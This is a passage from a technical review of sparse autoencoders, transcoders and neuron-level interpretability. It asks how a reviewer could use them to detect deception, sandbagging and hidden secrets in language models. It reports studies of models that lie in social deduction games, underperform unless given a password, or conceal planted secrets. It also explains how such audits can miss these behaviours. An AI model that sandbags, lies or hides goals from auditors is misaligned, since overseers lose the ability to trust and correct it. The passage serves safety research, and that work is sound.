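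DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried working without labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for the features that differed most between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the top features were for subjects such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", so the clusters may reflect the content of a trade order. A refusal to trade is also a poor proxy for an honest statement.

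A better comparison keeps the situation fixed and varies only whether the statement is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with statements from Among Us, sorting them by whether the speaker was an impostor and whether the statement was false. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had the same models replay 1,616 situations with an instruction to assert a specific falsehood. A feature that fires as strongly on impostors' true statements as on their lies is responding to the speaker's role. In the Secret Agenda game, a reviewer could make "I am a Liberal" true by changing the model's assigned side and leaving the speech unchanged.

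### When steering fails to stop a lie

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to prevent the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model. They used a dictionary from the company Goodfire, which they call LlamaScope, though it is unrelated to the Shanghai group's Llama Scope. Goodfire's dashboard let them set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (its maximum). They tried more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment, in a version of the game with snails and slugs. Llama kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Setting the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme didn't stop the lie. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop Llama from mentioning them, which showed that the dashboard worked.

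There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying but left the text barely coherent. Raising a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced confessions that read like public apologies. The researchers acknowledge that in some of the runs that broke down, they may have suppressed a real lying feature that Llama also needs to play the game.

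*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an honesty vector while it played the two impostors in Among Us. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another, with no measurable loss of ability. Win rate measures honesty only indirectly, but the result makes it more likely that DeLeeuw and colleagues chose the wrong features or strengths than that steering can't affect Llama's lying.

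The features in Among Us detected deception, but steering with them did not make the models lie less. AxBench found the same gap between detection and steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a feature that detects a behavior may fail to steer it. Ordinary prompts show how a model's output varies along the directions in which its activations naturally vary. Steering can push an activation in a direction the prompts don't cover, and two models that behave identically on every prompt could respond differently to that push.

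With the weights, a reviewer can estimate the reaction directly. Let F be the log-probability of a particular answer, x the activation, d the feature's direction and ε a small steering strength. Then

change in F ≈ ε · (d · ∇F(x))

Computing the gradient ∇F(x) takes one backward pass through the model. Guo and colleagues found that estimates using this gradient predicted the direction of the change from setting a single feature to zero in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first by association with the answer hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

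A deception feature that stays off and a deception feature that fails to steer are therefore separate negative results, and neither implies the other.

### Signs of sandbagging

A model is sandbagging when it hides its abilities during a test. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team fine-tuned five models, and a blue team had to find the sandbaggers. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. On a set of hacking exercises, Cedar solved 31% without the password and 58% with it, while Oak solved 28% and 41% respectively. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, and two after it was allowed to train them.

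The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's public dictionary to Cedar and Oak. The red team had made both models from Llama 3.3 70B, and the dictionary has 65,536 features for layer 50 of that model. The researchers ran 100 harmless requests and counted how often each feature was among the ten strongest. A dash means that the feature was not among that model's ten most frequent.

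| Feature's label (shortened) | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | – | 100 | 9 |
| Careful language with appropriate hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
| The assistant should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |
| Step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning | 20 | – | – |

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the features for errors, hedging and refusal could be weak evidence that a model is knowingly making mistakes. The evidence looks very weak, since the models were given ordinary requests on which they had no reason to underperform. The feature for Indonesian and Malay particles also has no obvious link to sandbagging. In the original Llama, no feature appeared in more than 20 of the 100 lists, whereas in Cedar one appeared in all of them. Fine-tuning may simply have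 shifted Cedar's activations in a direction that a few features happen to match. In that case, we can learn little about what Cedar is doing from the features' labels, which were written for the original model.

The password allows a better test, because it turns the sandbagging off without changing the weights. In Cedar, feature 17006, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", rose more on evaluations than on ordinary chat, and more without the password than with it. This difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the feature's lower activity in Cedar's ordinary chat, and it correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. In Oak, the feature was more active than in the original Llama, but about equally active with and without the password, so fine-tuning explains the rise better than sandbagging does.

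On the evaluations, the original Llama's strongest feature was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model never explicitly refused. A blue team that saw this in an unknown model might well have called it a sandbagger, even if the model was honest.

The blue team would have found such comparisons hard to make because it had neither the password nor the original Llama 3.3 70B, only a smaller Llama that it knew to be benign. A smaller model's dictionary has no matching feature numbered 17006, and features generally can't be matched between dictionaries for different models. The three benign models in the game came from other original models, so Taylor and colleagues didn't test them with SAEs and couldn't estimate how many false alarms the method would raise. They still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped.

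Finding no suspicious features wouldn't have ruled out sandbagging in Cedar either. The red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, and Taylor and colleagues note that it may have no robust concept of itself as underperforming. If so, even a perfect dictionary with perfect labels might show no active sandbagging feature while Cedar performed below its ability.

They suggest steering with the suspicious features as a stronger test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that steering with features related to evaluations can partly uncover sandbagging in Llama 3.3 70B. A reader of a related post, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, asked how much performance would recover with a random vector instead. This control matters because disturbing a model can by itself improve its scores. When Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Cedar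 and Oak, the best scores rose by an average of 9% on the tasks where the models sandbagged, but also by 4% where they performed well.

### Coffee and coffins

Labels can fail even for simple concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that people can use these features to steer models. The study used Llama Scope's 32,768-feature dictionaries for the residual stream at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Neuronpedia for labels and steering.

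The researchers confirmed the basic results. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, ranging in topic from physics to cappuccino. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

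Feature 30028 in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also fires on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote about a coffin without steering, but about a casket when they suppressed the feature. Both results indicate that the feature responds to the letters "coff", so the label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues see a deeper problem, because Anthropic aimed to find human concepts and this is a piece of spelling. They are right that such a feature is no use for tracking coffee, but the example doesn't show that the dictionary has misdescribed the model.

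A reviewer can catch such cases by inserting suspect words into unrelated text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that seemed to track reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these features fired after the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. The equivalent test for a deception feature would be to insert words such as "lie" and "trick" into an honest text.

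Feature 7546 in layer 18 has the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", and not on "coffee" alone. The same layer has four more features whose labels mention coffee or a close equivalent. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each of the five labels, and only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own list than the other four did. They tested the terms without surrounding sentences, which put feature 7546 at a disadvantage.

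Ronge and colleagues found features that fire far more strongly on the marker at the start of a text than on any word, and counted this as spurious. These high activations may mean little, because Llama Scope's training excluded that marker. It is harder to explain away a feature labelled as climate change that fires on 97% of tokens.

Steering a feature did not always make the model produce the concept in the feature's label. Slightly raising a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at twice that strength. Steering with a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin at every strength reported. Each result is a single continuation generated with a fixed random seed, and even a small change in an unrelated direction might switch the answer from baseball to soccer. Repeating each test with many seeds, and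 with random directions of the same length, would show how much of the change comes from the feature.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so nobody can use them to estimate how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on features for safety. This is a good reason not to trust an untested label, but a weaker reason to doubt a feature that someone has tested thoroughly. Applying the findings to Claude requires assuming that different models and dictionaries behave alike.

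### Looking in a wider dictionary or at another layer

A defender of SAEs can reasonably reply to most of these results that the missing feature may exist in a wider dictionary or at another layer. Ronge and colleagues used the smaller of Llama Scope's two dictionary sizes, and Gemma Scope offers wider dictionaries than the one in which DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for deception, so neither negative result rules out a better feature elsewhere.

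But searching further also produces more candidates that look right. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features that mention coffee across the 32 layers. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", yet fired on different words and had different effects when used for steering. Wider dictionaries also tend to have more feature absorption, and retraining a dictionary may produce different features.

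A larger search also makes lucky matches more likely. Suppose a reviewer has ten lies and ten honest statements, and looks for a feature that is higher on every lie than on every honest statement. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten items from twenty, so an unrelated feature passes with a probability of at most 1 in 184,756. Among the 1,048,576 features in the 32 dictionaries, five or six could be expected to pass by luck.

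She therefore needs to decide in advance which dictionaries to search, and to test any feature she finds on new examples. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, for example, applied a public SAE to a deceptive model that Anthropic had released for research, and found 43 features that passed a strict correction for the number of features tested. The signal appeared again in separately released data when measured on the assistant's replies alone, but averaging over whole conversations hid it. A comparison with the base model showed that deceptive training had created some of the differences, while others were existing language patterns that the training had amplified.

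If the wider search finds nothing, the reviewer should go back to the linear probe. If a probe detects the concept at a layer where no feature does, that suggests a fault in the dictionary. If probes fail at every layer too, she has some evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept on those texts, though a better probe or more examples could still change the result.

### Secrets that researchers had planted

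Public dictionaries have also helped researchers uncover facts they could confirm. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word without writing it. Another answered as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess each secret from a transcript, with or without information from public SAEs.

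To choose which features to show the auditor, the researchers scored each one by

score = average activation × log(1 / density)

With natural logarithms, a feature that fires on 97% of tokens has its average activation multiplied by about 0.03, and one that fires on 0.003% of tokens has it multiplied by about 10. Features that fire on almost every token therefore rank lower.

The researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check every guess. On ordinary prompts, the auditor guessed the secret more often with the SAE information than with the transcript alone in most settings. The same information from the base model, which had no planted secret, didn't improve the guesses or made them worse, so the signal came mostly from the secret and not from the wording of the prompts. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the base model could already partly decode. Methods that only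 exchange text with the model exposed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, and did better than the SAEs.

In an early version of the experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models on the secrets alone, which left such strong traces in the activations that the SAEs and similar methods worked unrealistically well. They corrected this in the final version by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

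The SAEs helped less when someone asked the model for its secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. If a reviewer asks a model whether it is hiding something and the relevant feature does not activate, the model may still be hiding something that it did not need to use in its answer.

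## December 2025 to autumn 2026: Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and transcoders

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after its interpretability team had cut back basic research on SAEs. In May 2026 the developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, released Qwen-Scope. The new suites fill several gaps that had limited outsiders' tests of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Gemma Scope 2 also contains many more transcoders. In 2026 researchers found that many of these transcoders' features closely match the model's own neurons. If so, someone who has a model's weights may not need a dictionary.

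### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer of these ten models has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, plus transcoders with and without a skip connection. These come in two sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and two levels of sparsity. For four layers of each model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, there is a wider choice, including residual stream SAEs with about a million features. The 2024 release covered only three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model and had transcoders only for the smallest.

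The new chat dictionaries differ from the 2024 ones in their training data as well as their number. In 2024 DeepMind trained chat dictionaries for three layers of one model, using ordinary text formatted as prompts. For the new ones, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma chat models answer them, and trained on the resulting conversations. They started each chat dictionary from a base dictionary, so a reviewer can compare a feature's direction before and after this further training. The comparison should show where the chat model differs from its base.

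Starting from the base dictionary may also hide concepts that exist only in the chat model, because such a concept gets its own feature only if training converts an old one. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier DeepMind results suggesting that few features need replacing, but a reviewer looking for one rare behaviour can't rely on that.

Gemma Scope 2 repeats one combination of size and L0 with other random seeds for each type of dictionary at the four selected layers, and for the dictionaries that span several layers. A reviewer who finds a deception feature at that setting can use the downloaded files alone to look for its counterpart in another run, by comparing encoder and decoder directions as Paulo and Belrose did. The 2024 files did not allow this test because DeepMind had used the same seed for all of them. For any other setting in Gemma Scope 2, the reviewer would still have to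 train a second dictionary herself.

Gemma Scope 2 includes two kinds of dictionary that span several layers. A crosscoder covers the residual stream at the four selected layers. Each feature reads from one of these layers and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones. A reviewer can use it to check whether a concept persists through the model, whereas separate SAEs would give unrelated feature numbers at each layer. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, are available for the 270M and 1B models. Outsiders can now repeat Anthropic's method and check the resulting diagrams by intervening in the model itself, though only on models that are probably far smaller than Haiku.

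McDougall and colleagues built these multi-layer dictionaries from features of the single-layer ones, then trained them further. In one crosscoder, the feature directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which they take as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations. It could also mean that the further training put little pressure on the directions to change. Finding the same feature in an SAE and a crosscoder is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is real.

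DeepMind also changed the training to address known faults, using a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce absorption and a penalty to discourage features that fire too often. With a strong enough penalty, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. That rules out cases like the "climate change" feature in Llama Scope, which fired on 97% of tokens. But whatever made such a feature fire is still in the activations, so it must end up in other features or in the reconstruction error.

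For a few dictionaries, the team added a short second phase of training that takes the model's predictions into account. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and grows as they change. The loss is

(MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

where MSE is the reconstruction error and β is a weight that the researchers choose. Training treats α as a constant at each step, so a 1% fall in KL counts β times as much as a 1% fall in MSE. This ties the dictionary as a whole more closely to the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model uses any particular feature.

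These changes did not settle how to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for the quality of an SAE or its features. DeepMind had said much the same in 2024. McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether SAEs can beat simple baselines on practical tasks and whether they can reveal hidden goals in auditing games.

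Of the many versions, Google DeepMind recommends the residual stream SAEs with 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding features linked to a behaviour, and the skip transcoders for tracing computations. McDougall and colleagues' download page for the 4B chat dictionaries describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270M base model, apparently because the text was copied from another page. The settings file saved with each dictionary is a safer guide and records its exact L0.

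### Qwen-Scope and an openly trained alternative

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) published 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each group has one residual-stream SAE per layer, with either 50 or 100 features active per token. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLP blocks. Most of the strongest open-weight models now use this design, but none of the Gemma models in DeepMind's two suites do.

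Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models. The exception is Qwen3.5 27B, whose dictionaries describe the chat version. The Qwen Team trained all the dictionaries on its private pretraining text, not on conversations. Anyone studying the chat version of one of the other six models first has to check how well the base model's dictionary fits it. The team also left out extremely large activations, which occur mostly at the first token of a text, so a feature's value at that position may mean little.

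The Qwen Team presents its dictionaries mainly as tools for developers. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Feature 6159, which responds to Chinese, was highly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. The team then added a penalty on language-specific features during fine-tuning to reduce unwanted switching between languages.

Training a model against a feature makes that feature weaker evidence of the model's behavior. The model can lower the penalty by no longer switching languages, or by switching without activating the feature. If a developer had trained a model against a deception feature in the same way, the feature's failure to activate in later tests would be little evidence that the model wasn't deceptive. A reviewer should therefore ask which features the developer used in training, and check that each one still activates on known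 examples.

Other researchers at Alibaba trained SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, which they describe in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, so outsiders can train comparable dictionaries on the same text. For the 8B model, the set covers only the residual stream of the first nine layers. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the researchers had not released the weights but promised them within months.

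He and colleagues tested a refusal feature by steering the 4B model with it. The refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% on one set of unsafe requests, but it also rose from 3% to 52% on safe requests, so the feature made the model more likely to refuse requests of either kind. Steering with a random feature cut the refusal rate on the unsafe requests to 2%. The researchers conclude that the choice of feature matters, which is probably right. However, they counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so nonsense answers would count as compliance, and the 2% may partly reflect steering that made the model incoherent.

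Their paper also compares five public suites. The table below draws on that comparison and adds random seeds, which it leaves out.

| Suite | Models | Parts of the model | Training text | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, mostly base | Attention, MLP and residual stream; transcoders for the 2B model | Private | The same one for every SAE |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Attention, MLP and residual stream; transcoders | Public (SlimPajama) | No extra seeds |
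| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 in five sizes, base and chat | Attention, MLP and residual stream; transcoders; crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes | Private; for chat, public prompts with Gemma's answers | Extra seeds for one setting of each type, mostly at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base | Residual stream | Private | No extra seeds |
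| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Attention, MLP and residual stream; for 8B, part of the residual stream | Public (FineWeb-Edu) | No extra seeds |

No suite yet combines a chat model, fully public training text and more than one seed. Gemma Scope 2 is the best place to start when checking whether a feature depends on chance in training. The suites trained on public text are more useful to a reviewer who suspects that the training text left something out.

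### What a transcoder lets an outsider check

A reviewer can replace an MLP block with the transcoder that imitates it and measure the rise in loss or the KL divergence from the original predictions. She can also replace every MLP block at once, producing a replacement model in which features compute the outputs of all the MLP blocks. This is a harder test because errors at one layer affect the inputs of the next.

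She can then trace which features feed into which others. For a given prompt, she fixes the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, which keeps the direct connections between transcoder features linear. Researchers call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. It also includes error nodes for the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. After removing weak connections, she tests the remaining ones by changing features in the original model.

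McDougall and colleagues drew such graphs for the 1B chat model on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to continue an abbreviation. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on the answer, and skip connections reduced the number further. A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, because shortcuts and skip connections can both leave out real steps.

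Two scores from Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through any error node. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, completeness is 80%, but only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence avoids errors over three steps. Behaviour that takes many steps can therefore get a low replacement score even if features supply most of the input at each step.

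The errors can be large. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for the base version of Qwen3 8B on the public Olmo 3 corpus and released it. It has 32,768 features at each of 36 layers, with 360 active per token across all layers. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averages 27% across the layers. With the same number of active features in every layer, the FVU was above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and letting the number vary by layer lowered it there by less than two percentage points. A reviewer who traces a suspicious answer and finds no deception feature should therefore check how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes before concluding anything.

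### Transcoder features that match single neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the MLP blocks that the transcoders approximate.

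The comparison needs a direction for each neuron. In these models, a neuron multiplies the block's input by two rows of weights to get two numbers, g and u. When g is large, its activation is roughly their product, which can be written as

g·u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

The neuron is therefore strongly positive when the input points along the sum of the two rows, and strongly negative when it points along their difference. Each neuron has two input directions, one for each sign, and one output direction that it adds to the block's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match the same neuron's directions with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder.

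In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. The share grows because larger models have more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other features, so they accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Early layers have few neuron features.

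These shares depend on the transcoder's training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features produced only 13% to 25% of the activations. The claim that most activations come from near-copies of neurons therefore applies to the late layers of some transcoders, not to transcoders in general.

They then tested which features match the block's computation by comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in the input changes the output. If a transcoder computes what the block computes, the two Jacobians should be similar. At layer 22 their cosine similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. By this measure, the full transcoder resembles the block only loosely, and nearly all of that resemblance comes from the neuron features.

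Neuron features also reappear more reliably when a transcoder is retrained with a different seed. In the TopK transcoders with about 262,000 features, roughly 20,400 had a close match in a second run, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. Increasing the dictionary to a million features raised the number of matches only to 22,000. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons if the positive and negative sides of each are counted separately.

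A reviewer with the weights can now check a suspicious transcoder feature in seconds by looking for its closest neuron. If the two match well, the feature corresponds to something in the model and would probably survive retraining. The lack of a match is harder to interpret. In the TopK runs, features without a match had often moved little from their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48, so training may have missed structure that exists. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many features in JumpReLU transcoders that recur across seeds without matching a neuron, but didn't investigate what these are.

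Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching features in three public transcoders. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Neurons without a dictionary

If the best transcoder features are copies of neurons, a reviewer could study the neurons instead. The company Goodfire, which had published its own SAEs, argued for this in autumn 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job.

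Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

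Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token corpus.

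The results are impressive, but some of the tests are easier than they sound. Random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about near misses like "coffin", which activates the "coffee" feature. The remaining 7.8% of activations can also be many. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer, the same share would be about 800 neurons per layer for each token, compared with the target of 10 to 150 features for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

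Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar limit. When they kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the result matched the MLP's original output less well than the average output did. After they trained a linear map to correct this, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the transcoder still reconstructed the MLP's output better.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply posted four days after Goodfire's paper, argues that the findings depend entirely on which texts Goodfire used. Because interpretability is meant to explain or predict unexpected behaviour, the post argues, methods should be tested on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, tokens that cause glitches, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. It suggests checking whether an explanation predicts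 the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Outsiders also don't know whether the findings hold for closed models with unpublished designs, though testingthewaters expects some of them to carry over.

The post gives no evidence that neurons fail on such texts. The same objection applies to dictionaries, because developers trained and tested most of them on ordinary text. It is still the right objection for a reviewer, who cares most about jailbreaks and other rare inputs.

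Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program address part of this gap. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it makes "John" a more likely output. The neuron's automated description, based only on when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

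The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons on safety tasks in open-weight models. Neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than trained classifiers. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The detection result resembles what researchers found for SAE features in 2025.

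### What dictionaries still add

For open-weight models, neurons have clear advantages as evidence. A neuron has the same index for everyone who downloads the model, and it doesn't depend on a dictionary's training run or random seed, or on which dictionary someone published. New transcoders should therefore have to outperform neurons, just as SAE probes had to outperform linear ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested eight transcoders on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, and neurons did at least as well as the transcoder features in all eight cases.

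Dictionaries did better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature for each phrase contained that phrase 75.6% of the time. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although it reached 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons. Gemma 3 4B also used three neurons with mixed meanings to translate the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded to red alone. The researchers aren't sure that the model itself uses such features as units. Still, a dictionary may be the better place for a reviewer to search for something narrow, such as a particular nerve agent or a planted password.

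Neurons also exist only in the MLP blocks. Most of the SAEs in these suites are trained on the residual stream or attention outputs, which have no comparable built-in units, so studying neurons is not a direct substitute for them.

The remaining reason concerns closed models. A neuron's directions are rows and columns of the model's weight matrices, so a company can't publish its neurons without publishing a large part of the model. It could release a dictionary separately, but the features that match neurons would still expose part of the model. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 32,000 features contained a match for 78% of the neurons, and one with 262,000 features contained a match for 93%. Matches with a cosine of 0.7 are too rough to rebuild the block exactly, but a developer who published such a transcoder would reveal the approximate directions of most of that layer's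 neurons.

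## 2026: what a good reconstruction score hides

Almost every published dictionary comes with a reconstruction score, and a developer that withholds its model may offer little other evidence of quality. Two studies from 2026 show that a dictionary can score well without finding the features a reviewer cares about. In one, a single direction held most of the variance in the activations, so a dictionary that reconstructed this direction scored well despite large errors elsewhere. In the other, partly random dictionaries came close to trained ones on several standard tests.

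### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest because a handful of their entries are enormous. Researchers call these entries massive activations. Early MLP blocks produce them, often on the first token of a text, and they draw the attention of later layers to that token. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. It puts that weight on the token with the massive activations, which researchers call an attention sink.

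Delisle and Tan studied how massive activations affect SAE scores in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on the middle layers of ten models. In these layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

One direction can account for this much because variance is an average of squared distances, so a few very long vectors can dominate it. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, spread over many directions, and one token in 100 is shifted by 60 units in a fixed direction. The shift adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 60², or about 36, to the variance, so that direction accounts for about 97% of the total. If the shift is 300 units, it accounts for 99.9%.

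Models depend on this direction, but in some of them it carries hardly any information about the text. When Delisle and Tan set the PC1 component to its overall average on every token, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, but it barely changed when they used a separate average for each position in the text. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. But Qwen 2.5 7B's loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44 even with the separate averages.

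### Splitting the score in two

The reconstruction error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the error. The difference between x and the average activation x̄ splits the same way. If V is the total variance and w1 is the share of it along PC1, the variance in all other directions is (1 − w1)·V, which Delisle and Tan call the content variance.

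Each part has its own fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so the total squared error is

w1·V·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1)·V·FVU_content

and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w1·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1)·FVU_content

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Without it, the formula becomes

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w1)

For GPT-2, the SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance, so FVU_total is about 0.004. PC1 holds about 0.97 of the variance (w1), which leaves 0.03 for the other directions. The SAEs therefore missed about 13% of the variance outside PC1 (0.004 / 0.03). With unrounded inputs (0.004428 and 0.9685), the formula gives 14.06%, which matches the measured value.

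The gap is much larger for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the content. A dictionary that reconstructed the first principal component perfectly and nothing else would explain 99.89% of the variance.

| Model | PC1's share of the variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
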